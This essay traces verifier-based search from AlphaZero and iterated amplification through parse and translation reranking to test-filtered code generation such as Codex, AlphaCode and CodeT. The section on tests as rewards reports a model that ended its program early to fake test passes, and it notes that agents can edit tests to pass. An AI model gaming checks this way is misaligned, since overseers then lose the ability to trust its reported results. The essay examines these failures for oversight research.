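DeepMind posted its AlphaZero paper on 5 December 2017, during the conference where the Hex team presented its work. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post written twelve days later, describes AlphaZero as a generalisation of AlphaGo Zero that needs the rules of a two-player strategy game and "copious hardware".

AlphaGo Zero had relied on a few facts about Go. For example, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a position, so the program got eight training positions from each one. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero didn't use it. Its value function predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in a draw. AlphaZero also dropped the 55% test and always generated games with the latest network, so the test was evidently not essential.

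| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Chess experts reasonably objected that Stockfish had played with too little memory and a rigid limit of one minute a move. DeepMind then ran a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions and published the results in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero still won, with 155 wins and 6 losses.

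All three games have exact rules and a final score. Researchers later applied the loop to theorem proving, using a proof checker in place of the score. STaR, a method for training language models on their own reasoning, uses known answers in a similar way.

### Amplification, where nobody keeps score

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a similar loop before either 2017 paper. In February 2016 he published ALBA, a proposal in which an agent with extra time to think oversees the training of its successor. That October he presented the thinking step as a separate research problem in *Capability amplification*, which he reposted on the forum LessWrong in 2019. Amplification means calling a weak policy many times to reach a better decision than a single call would. Training a new policy to produce that decision directly is now known as distillation, and the whole loop as iterated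 amplification.

Suppose someone has to say whether a 300-page lease allows subletting, but has time to read only ten pages. Thirty copies of an AI assistant read ten pages each and report what they found, and the person combines the reports. The assistant then learns, through training, to give the combined answer directly. If it learned this perfectly, thirty copies of the new assistant could handle 9,000 pages in the next round.

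On 19 October 2017, the day after DeepMind's announcement, Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. He called the program "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy" and matched it to his scheme piece by piece. The network is the weak policy, tree search is the amplification, and training on the search is the distillation. (He also mentioned a rollout to see who wins. AlphaGo Zero had dropped rollouts, so he may have meant the completed games of self-play.)

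DeepMind and Christiano differed, however, on the role people should play. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), gave the ambition as superhuman performance "with no human input", because human knowledge may be too expensive, unreliable or unavailable. Christiano wanted to keep human judgement in the loop because he saw no reliable way to write down what people care about as a score. If each round of amplification kept the policy aligned while making it more capable, repeating the rounds could produce a very capable system that was still aligned. He thought letting a well-meaning policy "think longer" might do this for goals in the real world, but he did not think tree search would.

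Every simulated game of Go produces a winner, but iterated amplification has no equivalent, as a commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* observed. Without such a score, nothing outside the loop shows when it has gone wrong. Suppose each of the thirty reports on the lease has a 2% chance of being wrong, errors are independent, and a single error spoils the combined answer. The answer is then right about 55% of the time (0.98 to the power of 30). This may still beat the assistant's own guess about the whole lease, so the round counts as an improvement. But if thirty assistants, each wrong about 45% of the time, take on the 9,000 pages, the chance that all of them are right is less than one in ten million. These assumptions are harsh, since a careful person would ask for second opinions and notice some contradictions.

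Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the scheme in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, posted in October 2018. They cite Anthony, Tian and Barber and the AlphaGo Zero paper, and describe iterated amplification as closely related to expert iteration but without an external reward. On five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, their system learned nearly as well as one trained on correct answers. A short program played the part of the human, so the experiments show that the loop can learn by breaking problems into parts but don't test whether it preserves human judgement.

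### Borrowed or invented twice

Christiano had published the loop in general form by October 2016, seven months before the Hex paper and a year before AlphaGo Zero, so alignment research could not have taken it from either publication. He may have had the first AlphaGo in mind, since it came out a month before ALBA, but that program did not train its policy on the results of its own search. Training on the output of a better but slower decision procedure was also already an old idea, and alignment and capabilities researchers could both have picked it up from earlier reinforcement learning.

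Influence in the other direction also looks unlikely. The AlphaGo Zero paper cites no alignment work, and DeepMind was using the paper's algorithm to beat professionals within about three months of Christiano's October 2016 post. The missing citations don't prove a lack of influence, especially since Christiano was writing a paper on learning from human preferences with DeepMind researchers in the first half of 2017. But building and training AlphaGo Master must have taken a good part of those three months, and the repeated training in AlphaGo Lee came even earlier.

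Most likely, Christiano, DeepMind and the Hex team each arrived at the loop independently, and alignment research then used the game programs as evidence. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano had judged the problem less tractable than the others he outlined. The day after the AlphaGo Zero announcement, he called finding a form of amplification that preserves alignment "a tractable problem today". A year of more thought may explain part of that change, and the two statements don't strictly conflict.

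Oversight research probably had close to zero counterfactual impact on expert iteration in games. If Christiano had written nothing, two capability teams would still have published the method in 2017. This conclusion doesn't extend to amplification without a score, because DeepMind and the Hex team had a winner at the end of every game and no reason to look for a substitute. Amplification without a score may also perform worse. Another commenter on Christiano's post guessed that there was only a 5% chance that OpenAI could build an aligned system this way in at most twice the time an unaligned one would take. If that guess is even roughly right, a team interested only in capability would have had little reason to develop this version of the loop.

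## Reranking in parsing, translation and dialogue before reasoning models

Researchers were training verifiers for language by 2000, even though a translated sentence has no final score like a game of Go and can be compared with human translations only where those exist. Within a few years, reranking was a common way to improve parsers and translation systems. It was used mainly because a second model that sees only finished candidates can take the whole output into account, which a generator built for speed cannot do.

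### What a fast parser cannot use

A parser takes a sentence and returns a tree that groups its words into phrases. The tree shows that the anchovies belong with the pizza in "she ate pizza with anchovies", while the fork belongs with the eating in "she ate pizza with a fork". Long sentences have an enormous number of possible trees, so many parsers use dynamic programming. When they find two equivalent analyses of the same stretch of words, they keep only the more probable one. This is safe only if nothing elsewhere in the sentence could make the discarded analysis the better one, so the parser's score has to depend on small, local pieces of the tree.

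In *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, Collins and Koo give an example from the simpler task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Almost every sentence has a verb, so a labelling without one is probably wrong. A standard tagger moves through the sentence from state to state. To use this rule, it must record in each state whether a verb has appeared, which doubles the number of states. Ten such yes-or-no rules would multiply the number by 1,024. A model that scores finished labellings needs only one extra feature per rule. For the verb rule, the feature equals 1 if the labelling contains a verb and 0 otherwise.

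### Reranking parse trees

Collins introduced his reranker in 2000, and he and Koo published the fuller account in 2005. An existing parser produced an average of 27 candidate trees per training sentence. Researchers call such a list of a generator's most probable outputs an n-best list. The reranker then scored each tree x by

F(x) = a₀L(x) + a₁h₁(x) + … + aₘhₘ(x).

L(x) is the log probability that the parser gave the tree. Each h is 1 if the tree has a certain feature and 0 otherwise, and each a is a learned weight. Collins and Koo started with over 500,000 features, of which 11,673 ended up with nonzero weights.

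They trained the weights on 36,000 newspaper sentences for which people had drawn the correct trees. For each sentence they took the candidate closest to the human tree and computed its margin M over each rival, meaning its score minus the rival's score. Training minimised the sum of

S × e^(−M)

over all rivals, where S measures how much worse the rival is. A rival that trails the best candidate by 2 points adds 0.14 × S to the sum, and one that leads it by 1 point adds 2.7 × S. Training therefore concentrates on bad trees that score too high.

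To produce candidate parses for training the reranker, Collins and Koo parsed the training sentences in batches of 2,000, each time with a parser trained on the other 34,000. A parser does unrealistically well on sentences it was trained on, so holding out each batch exposed the reranker to the kinds of mistakes a parser makes on new text.

The standard measure of parsing accuracy, the F-score, combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that it finds. Reranking raised the F-score from 88.2% to 89.75%, a 13% reduction in error.

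Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, found an efficient way to list the 50 best trees, taking only two or three times as long as finding one. Their reranker used over a million features. Some of them measured whether phrases joined by "and" have the same internal structure, which a parser can't check if it has already discarded the matching analysis of one phrase. The training loss for each sentence was

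−log [e^F(best) / Σ e^F(y)],

where the sum runs over all trees y in the list, plus a penalty on large weights. If the list holds only one rival, this becomes log(1 + e^(−M)), the same form of loss that alignment researchers later used for reward models trained on human comparisons.

Reranking raised the F-score from 89.7% to 91.0%, a large gain over the parser that supplied the candidates but a small one over the best earlier result from any parser, 90.7%. When Charniak and Johnson ran their reranker on Collins's lists, it reached only 90.4%, so their better lists accounted for part of the gain.

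Both pairs of researchers wanted more accurate parsing. Collins and Koo also expected the method to work for speech recognition, translation and text generation, and noted that others had used similar ranking in text generation in 2001. Reranking with a learned scorer did not need oversight research to get started.

### A thousand translations per sentence

In *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004), Och, Gildea and colleagues reranked the top 1,000 English translations of each Chinese sentence. Building long-range features into the search would have been very complicated, but a reranker let a large team try hundreds of features on a common platform. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations.

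The best combination of features raised BLEU from 31.6 to 32.9. Most of the gain came from one feature, which reached 32.5 by itself. This feature was the probability of the Chinese sentence given the English one, according to an early translation model that ignores word order. It penalises missing content words, which the baseline system tended to leave out. For example, if the Chinese sentence mentions an old man and the English translation mentions only a man, the Chinese word for "old" gets a low probability because nothing in the English makes it likely.

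Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004), in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, tried to improve how the reranker learns. They argued that methods from parsing don't carry over directly, because a sentence has several good translations and it is often unclear which is best. One of their algorithms therefore learns only to score candidates near the top of the quality ranking higher than those near the bottom. Whenever a good candidate doesn't outscore a bad one by a set margin, the algorithm adds the good one's feature values to the weights and subtracts the bad one's.

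With the baseline features plus four others, including the backward score, this algorithm reached 32.8. The standard method, which tunes the weights directly for BLEU, reached 32.6. The difference was not significant. The choice of features apparently mattered more than the method used to weight them.

### Translating backwards

Noisy-channel reranking gives the backward score a central place. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a translation y given a source sentence x is proportional to p(x|y) × p(y). The first factor asks how well the translation accounts for the source, and the second how plausible it is as a sentence. In practice, researchers add the ordinary forward score and rank finished translations by

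log p(y|x) + λ₁ log p(x|y) + λ₂ log p(y),

with the weights λ₁ and λ₂ tuned on separate data. A language model supplies p(y), and it can learn from ordinary text without translations, which is far more plentiful.

*Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (Yee, Ng and colleagues, 2019) measured how much each part of the method improved German-to-English news translation.

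| Scores used (BLEU) | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 50 candidates | 100 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward only | 39.1 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 39.2 |
| Forward and backward | 39.7 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Forward and language model | 40.0 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| All three | 40.8 | 41.5 | 42.8 | 43.2 |

The top row shows that a longer list does not help without new information for choosing from it. The gain in the bottom row is larger than the two partial combinations would suggest. A language model alone can give a high score to a fluent sentence that has lost part of the meaning, and the backward score detects such omissions.

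Yee and colleagues also tried using all three scores during the search, while the translation was still incomplete. This reached only 41.0 on the sentences used for the table, which the team had also used to tune the weights. On a separate test set it reached 36.2, compared with 37.7 for reranking 50 finished translations. The backward model also gained much more than its rivals from seeing more of the translation, which is unusually direct evidence that reranking works because the second model sees the whole output.

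The top entries for four language directions in a 2019 news translation contest used the method, and Facebook used it to select every translation it submitted the following year, according to *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (2020).

*Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019) describes reranking 50 candidates every time the system decoded, both for its final output and for the artificial translations, in either direction, that it produced as training data. So by 2019 a capability team was already training a generator on outputs that a second scorer had selected.

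### Choosing the most typical candidate

Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the output most similar to the other candidates. It needs a similarity measure but no separately trained verifier. Speech researchers used it in 2000, and in 2004 Kumar and Byrne, in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, applied it to translation. Each candidate y gets the score

Σ p(y′|x) × u(y, y′), summed over all candidates y′,

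where p(y′|x) is the probability of candidate y′ and u is the similarity between the two, for example their BLEU score. The highest total wins.

Suppose a system has three candidate translations of the French "Elle a manqué son train", each four words long, and measures the similarity of two candidates as the fraction of words they share.

| Candidate | Probability | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Score |
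| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. It lacked its train | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| B. She missed her train | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| C. She missed the train | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.61 |

B's score, for example, is 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.64. Picking the most probable candidate would return A, which is wrong. B scores highest because it is similar to C, and together they have 60% of the probability. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) points out that the method also protects against an empty translation, because an empty string is very unlike the other candidates.

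That paper estimated the scores from 30 random samples per sentence, whereas earlier systems had mostly used n-best lists. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) argues that n-best lists give a biased estimate because they contain only the translations the search ranked highly.

If similarity is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the method picks the most probable output. If similarity is 1 whenever two solutions reach the same final answer, the method becomes majority voting. As with any vote, if most candidates share a mistake, the chosen output will probably contain it too.

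### Sampling in dialogue and storytelling

Neural chatbots used an even simpler form of reranking. Google's Meena (2020) sampled several replies and returned the one to which the same model assigned the highest probability. This could discard odd replies produced by random sampling, but it could not correct errors in those probabilities.

Nichols and colleagues' 2020 storytelling project, which Cobbe and colleagues named as a precedent for their maths verifier, did bring in new information. A language model produced several continuations of a story it was writing with a person, and a ranker trained on human workers' preferences chose among them. The training signal had to come from people's judgements because a story has no reference answer to compare with.

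This makes the project closer to alignment work than any of the parsers were. But it is weak evidence about what would have happened without that work, because it came three years after Christiano's 2017 paper with OpenAI and DeepMind researchers on learning from human preferences. The parsing and translation rerankers are much better evidence because they came earlier, but they learned from correct trees and reference translations rather than human preferences.

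### Limits of the list and the scorer

A reranker can only choose from the candidates on its list. Researchers measured this limit with an oracle, a hypothetical reranker that always picks the best candidate. For Charniak and Johnson's parser, the oracle's F-score was 91.4% with two trees per sentence, 94.8% with ten and 96.8% with fifty. Their real reranker scored 91.0% with fifty trees, slightly below the oracle's score with two, and achieved less than a fifth of the improvement possible with fifty trees.

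Oracle scores can overstate how much reranking could improve a system. Och and colleagues found that an oracle choosing from 1,024 translations reached 40.0 BLEU, compared with 35.8 for human translators, when they used the same reference translations to choose and to grade. When they chose with one reference and graded with the other three, the oracle reached 31.7, compared with 28.3 for the system's first choice. Much of the apparent room for improvement came from matching the wording of particular references.

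The scorer can also be wrong. Och and colleagues tried a parser's probability as a feature, hoping it would favour grammatical English, but BLEU appeared to fall. On average, the parser gave higher probability to the system's ungrammatical first choices than to the human translations. The team suggested this was because machine output uses fewer rare words. Even checking for a verb was unreliable. In the output "China 14 open border cities achievements remarkable", the tagger labelled "achievements" as a verb, though the word was never used that way in its training data. The tagger had been trained on well-formed newspaper sentences, in which a verb in that position was likely.

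Longer lists give a faulty scorer more chances to choose a bad candidate. If one candidate in 200 is bad but always gets the top score, a list of 10 independent samples has about a 5% chance of containing such a candidate, a list of 100 about 39% and a list of 1,000 more than 99%. Yee and colleagues saw no decline in results with up to 100 translations, perhaps because their three scores rarely overrated the same bad translation. But in 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that their maths verifier's results improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then got worse.

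## Running candidate programs and discarding those that fail

Programmers can check a program by running it, which nobody can do with a translation. If the program crashes or prints the wrong output, it is wrong, however highly a learned scorer rates it. Researchers who wanted computers to write programs therefore had a verifier that took little effort to use long before language models, and by 2022 DeepMind was using one to pick ten programs out of a million. But such a verifier is only as reliable as its tests, and several widely used sets of tests turned out to be poor.

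### Examples as the specification

Program synthesis means automatically writing a program that meets a specification. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) traces this to work from around 1970, in which a theorem prover searched for a proof that satisfied a logical specification and the system extracted the program from the proof. Later researchers more often specified a task by examples. FlashFill (2011), for instance, used pairs of inputs and outputs to find programs that process text in a spreadsheet. Most classical systems generated candidates by searching through the programs of some small language, then verified them against the examples and kept those that fitted.

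Suppose the only example is that an input of 3 should give 9. Squaring the number fits, but so does tripling it, and so does adding 6 to it. A second example, 4 giving 16, rules out tripling and adding 6. "Multiply by 7 and subtract 12" fits both examples, but a third, 5 giving 25, rules it out. Each new example removes some wrong programs, but if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no finite list of examples removes every wrong program.

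### Running a query before it is finished

Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding*, checked queries while generating them. They wanted to let people question a database in plain English, without knowing the query language SQL. Their models wrote a query piece by piece while keeping the few most probable versions. An unfinished SQL query can often run, so the system ran each version at suitable points and dropped any that raised an error or returned nothing.

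In the paper's example, one candidate program tries to select opponents "greater than" the name Haugar, which causes an error. Another searches for an opponent called UEFA and finds none. The system drops both and continues with the other candidates.

The method needed no retraining. On WikiSQL, a set of questions about tables from Wikipedia, it raised one model's accuracy from 78.4% to 83.8% and another's from 71.9% to 78.3%. The check has no access to the right answer and removes only queries that look impossible, including any that return nothing. If someone asks which teams lost every match and no team did, the check throws out the correct query.

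### Codex and pass@k

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (July 2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues described OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on public code. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks they wrote for the purpose, with an average of 7.7 tests per task. Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one sample each, and when it generated 100 samples per task, at least one passed the tests on 70.2% of them.

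They reported results as pass@k, a measure they credited to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. It is the coverage of k samples, with a program counted as right if it passes every test. Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate. The Codex team instead drew n = 200 samples, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

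where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. With 10 samples of which 2 pass, and k = 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is about 53%. The estimate is unbiased because any k of the n samples are as good as a fresh draw of k, and the formula averages over all such choices. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 49% here and is too low on average.

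Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise the sample that passes. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the tasks with one sample. With 100 samples per task, choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average log probability per token solved 44.5%, while choosing with the tests solved 77.5%. The 77.5% overstates how well the method works, because the same tests both chose and graded the samples.

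Chen and colleagues also ran a fairer experiment on APPS, a set of problems from coding websites. They drew 1,000 samples per problem, kept those that passed the three examples in the problem statement, and graded the survivors on the full tests. On introductory problems, a single submission succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% without the filter. Submitting all 1,000 samples would have solved 25.0%, so three examples were enough to recover most of the coverage. (APPS has weak tests, so all these figures are probably too high.)

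Unlike scoring a parse tree, running a candidate program also risks damaging the computer or leaking data. OpenAI built an isolated environment to run Codex's output safely.

### AlphaCode

In February 2022, DeepMind announced AlphaCode, a system that wrote programs for coding competitions. Entrants get a long problem description with an example or two, and the organisers judge their programs on hidden tests. Entrants lose points for wrong submissions, so the team limited AlphaCode to ten submissions per problem. AlphaCode worked in five steps.

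1. The model wrote up to a million programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++. For variety, the team put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt.
2. The system ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed, about 99% of them.
3. A separate model, trained for the purpose, wrote new test inputs.
4. The system ran the surviving programs on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs.
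5. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest.

The random tags changed which methods the model tried. On one puzzle about prime numbers, the tag "number theory" led to 29 correct programs in 2,048 samples and the tag "brute force" to 9.

The grouping was necessary because filtering left too many programs. With the largest model, an average of 0.73% of programs passed the examples, or about 7,300 out of a million. Many were the same program written differently, so submitting ten at random could repeat the same mistake several times.

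Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list, and the only example is that [3, 8, 5] should give 5. Twenty programs pass this example.

| Group | What the programs return | Output for [7, 7, 2] | Output for [6, 1, 9, 4, 2] | Number of programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | Second item from the top, counting repeats | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Q | Second-largest distinct value (correct) | 2 | 6 | 6 |
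| R | Last item in the list | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| S | Middle item after sorting | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The first submission comes from P and fails, and the second comes from Q and passes. Two programs picked at random would include a correct one only 52% of the time.

The system only checks which programs agree, so nobody has to know the right outputs for the new inputs. This made the input-writing model's job much easier than a verifier's. Even an invalid input, such as an empty list, can help separate programs, though it can also split correct programs that handle it differently. The team suggested that taking the largest groups first worked best because correct programs tend to behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many ways. Group P is an exception because many of its programs make the same mistake about repeats. The other submissions allow for such cases.

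### What each step added

With a million samples, AlphaCode solved 34.2% of held-out validation problems within ten submissions. The team had also used these problems to tune the system. With 100,000 samples, AlphaCode solved 31.8% of them and 29.6% of a separate test set, so tuning probably made only a modest difference.

The team also simulated entering ten contests on Codeforces, a competition website, each with more than 5,000 participants. AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average, slightly below the median entrant. To calculate this ranking, the team submitted the programs after the contests, estimated the time penalties, and assumed that 7,500 of Google's specialised chips had run throughout each contest.

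In another experiment on the validation set, Li and colleagues compared four ways of choosing what to submit. When they picked ten programs at random, drawing more samples did not help, because a larger pool does not make a random ten any better. With filtering, the solve rate rose as the number of samples grew, and clustering raised it further. Perfect selection, which is the same as coverage, still had a far higher solve rate than either.

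The effect of clustering depended on the number of samples. These are the results for a model with about a billion parameters.

| Samples per problem | Solved with filtering | Solved with filtering and clustering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 28.4% |

Clustering added nothing at 1,000 samples, most likely because an average of only about six programs per problem passed the filter, and the system could submit all six. At a million samples, thousands passed, and clustering added 4.2 percentage points.

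AlphaCode also contained a rudimentary learned verifier. During training, the model learned to predict whether a person's submission was correct, and this extra training signal helped the generator. The team didn't use these predictions when sampling, and selected programs by running them.

### Counting agreement

Two other teams soon published similar methods. In April 2022, Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, applied minimum Bayes risk decoding, already familiar from translation, to the results of running programs. Each candidate program p gets the loss

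L(p) = Σ ℓ(p, q), summed over all candidates q,

where ℓ is 0 if p and q give the same output on every test input and 1 otherwise. The lowest loss wins. A program in a group of g out of N candidates has a loss of N − g, so the method picks from the largest group, as AlphaCode does for its first submission. (Programs that crash count as disagreeing with everything.) In the example above, the loss is 11 for group P and 14 for group Q, so it picks P and gets the answer wrong. AlphaCode could recover with its second submission, but Shi and colleagues allowed only one.

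Even so, agreement was a useful signal. On Spider, a set of database questions, a randomly sampled query was right 48.5% of the time, and the query the method chose from 25 was right 63.6%. The method needed no expected outputs.

In July 2022 a Microsoft team took the further step of having the model write the expected outputs as well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, asked a single model for both programs and tests, with up to 500 tests per problem on HumanEval. They grouped programs that passed exactly the same tests and scored each group by

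number of programs × number of tests passed.

If group P has nine programs and passes five of ten generated tests, and group Q has six programs and passes nine, P scores 9 × 5 = 45 and Q scores 6 × 9 = 54. The correct group, Q, scores higher despite being smaller.

Group size can also compensate for bad tests. In one real task, programs had to check whether every number in a list was below a threshold. The correct group had 61 programs and passed 218 tests, while a group that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold had 30 programs and passed 226. Ranking by tests alone would have chosen the wrong group, but multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gave the correct group the higher score, 13,298 to 6,780.

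With the strongest Codex model and one submission, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%, while the CodeT team's reimplementation of AlphaCode's clustering reached 55.1%. With ten submissions, CodeT reached 86.6% and the clustering 84.4%, so the generated outputs improved on clustering mainly when only one submission was allowed.

CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree by chance, but this assumption fails when the model misreads the task. One description used "sum(first index value, last index value)" to mean adding the first and last numbers, but the programs in the winning group added up the whole list. That group had four programs and passed 138 tests, while the runner-up had three and passed 158. With the weakest Codex model, 53 of 164 tasks had a correct program that was not in the winning group. The team attributed most of these cases to the model misunderstanding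 the description. If one model writes both the programs and the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both.

Tests written by a stronger model improved the scores of weaker generators. CodeGen, a smaller open model, scored 36.7% with its own tests and 47.7% with tests from the strongest Codex model. CodeGen had already generated some correct programs that its own tests were too poor to identify.

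AlphaCode, Shi and colleagues' method and CodeT appeared within about five months, but they were not fully independent discoveries. Shi and colleagues' April paper cites AlphaCode, and the July CodeT paper cites both. Still, the three teams gave different reasons for much the same operation. DeepMind wanted to avoid wasting submissions on duplicates, Shi and colleagues extended a method from translation, and the CodeT team adapted a 1981 algorithm for fitting models to noisy data. Since the idea could be reached in several ways, someone would probably have found it soon even if any one of these teams had not. In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) showed that several other methods are special cases of minimum Bayes risk, though the papers that introduced them never mention it.

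Researchers still use these methods. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses CodeT as a baseline on a harder benchmark, but with at most 100 tests per problem because writing tests for long problems is resource-intensive. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses agreement between programs and tests to discard bad tests, rather than to choose programs as CodeT does.

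### Wrong programs that pass

All these methods depend on tests to choose a program or to measure how well the choice worked. Li and colleagues checked how often wrong programs pass the tests. For each dataset, they took 50 problems their model had apparently solved and examined by hand one passing program per problem.

| Dataset | Average tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
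| APPS | 21.0 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% |
| CodeContests, before extra tests | 12.4 | 62% |
| CodeContests, as released | 203.7 | 4% |

CodeContests is the team's own dataset. They added tests to it by slightly changing existing inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping two letters. They ran 30 correct human-written programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They then removed problems that still had too few tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that always prints that answer, such as YES, would pass.

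Together these changes cut the false positive rate from 62% to 4%. The 4% is 2 programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be above 10%, but the improvement is far too large to be luck. The improvement also relied on having 30 known correct programs for a problem, which a supervisor doesn't have when checking work that no person has done before.

The tests remained bad at catching slow programs. Of the programs that passed the improved tests, 46% were either wrong or too slow for the contest. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) ran 22 C++ programs from AlphaCode's website, all of which had solved their problems, on the largest inputs the rules allowed. They reported that eight took more than five seconds, though their table of running times shows nine. The Codeforces rankings don't depend on the dataset's tests,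 because the AlphaCode team submitted the programs for those rankings to Codeforces' own judge.

The 30% estimate for HumanEval also affects the results for Codex and CodeT, since both teams graded programs with its tests. Their true accuracy was probably lower than reported, but the estimate comes from a different model's programs, so it can't simply be subtracted from their scores. The comparison between CodeT and AlphaCode's clustering is more reliable because both were graded with the same tests.

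### Right programs that fail

Tests can reject correct programs as well as pass wrong ones, and making a test stricter or looser often just exchanges one error for the other. About a quarter of the problems in AlphaCode's validation set seemed to allow several right answers, such as any list that meets a condition. The team's checker accepted only the most common answer from human-written programs, so it marked some correct programs wrong. When the team tried accepting any answer those human-written programs had given, far more wrong programs passed.

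While preparing training data, the Codex team found that tests could penalise a valid program if the problem description left out a detail. They had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and dropped any that it failed every time. This removed problems with unfair tests, but also fair problems that were too hard for Codex.

Five years later, the same fault damaged one of the field's main benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified uses tests to judge models' fixes to real problems from open-source software projects. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to a report in The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model could fix every bug correctly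 and still score well below 100%. The share of faulty tests is probably lower in the rest of the set, which models failed less often. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores.

### Tests as a reward

Tests can also help train the generator. AlphaCode's training data included human programs labelled as correct or incorrect, and when sampling, the team always told the model that the solution was correct. In July 2022, CodeRL used the results of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers of reasoning models later did the same on a larger scale, and also rewarded correct answers to maths problems.

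As with any verifier, a test's faults do more damage in training than in selection. Training against a test that rejects correct programs pushes the model away from sound solutions and towards guessing details the task never mentioned. A model can also learn to exploit flaws in the test. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned during reinforcement learning to end its program before all the tests had run, which the grading system counted as a pass.

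*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests before the program and may revise either one when a test fails. This is sensible, since generated tests are often wrong, and human programmers do it too. But the model can make a wrong program pass by changing the test, so someone who relies on the result needs a check that the model can't edit.

### Safety in papers about capability

AlphaCode's stated purpose was to make programmers more productive and programming more accessible. Its paper cites Cobbe and colleagues' maths verifiers, also built for performance, as related work on drawing many samples. It also discusses risks, including malware and systems that "recursively write and improve themselves", but safety was not its aim. Julian Schrittwieser, one of the paper's joint first authors, had worked on AlphaGo Zero, so AlphaCode had closer links to DeepMind's game programs than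 to alignment research.

The Codex paper is a more mixed case, since Jan Leike was among its authors and it has a section on misalignment. It showed that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The team also trained a model to describe in English what a program does, which they said was for safety reasons. They then tried it as a reranker, choosing the program from which the model could best recover the original description, as with the backward score in translation. This beat random choice but did worse than ranking by Codex's own average log probability, so in this instance a tool built for safety added nothing to capability.

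Oversight research probably had almost no effect on whether people used tests to filter programs. People had used examples as specifications for years, the SQL work had shown in 2018 that execution could guide a neural network, and programming contests supplied the problems and the tests. Safety research has more likely affected how developers guard against models that exploit their tests. The Codex paper warned in 2021 that a capable but misaligned model trained on users' approval might write obfuscated code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful.

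## Proof checkers as judges and as sources of reward

A proof about a program can cover every possible input, while tests try only some of them. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by the rules of a logic, so it accepts hardly any wrong proofs. In the earlier formula for the share of accepted samples that are right, b is so close to zero that people can rely on an accepted proof even if the generator rarely succeeds.

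Proof checkers made theorem proving attractive to teams that wanted to train language models on automatic feedback. OpenAI built a prover trained this way in 2020, and in 2024 one from DeepMind solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a checker can't verify that the statement it checked is the one somebody meant to prove.

### A proof that 3 + 2 = 5

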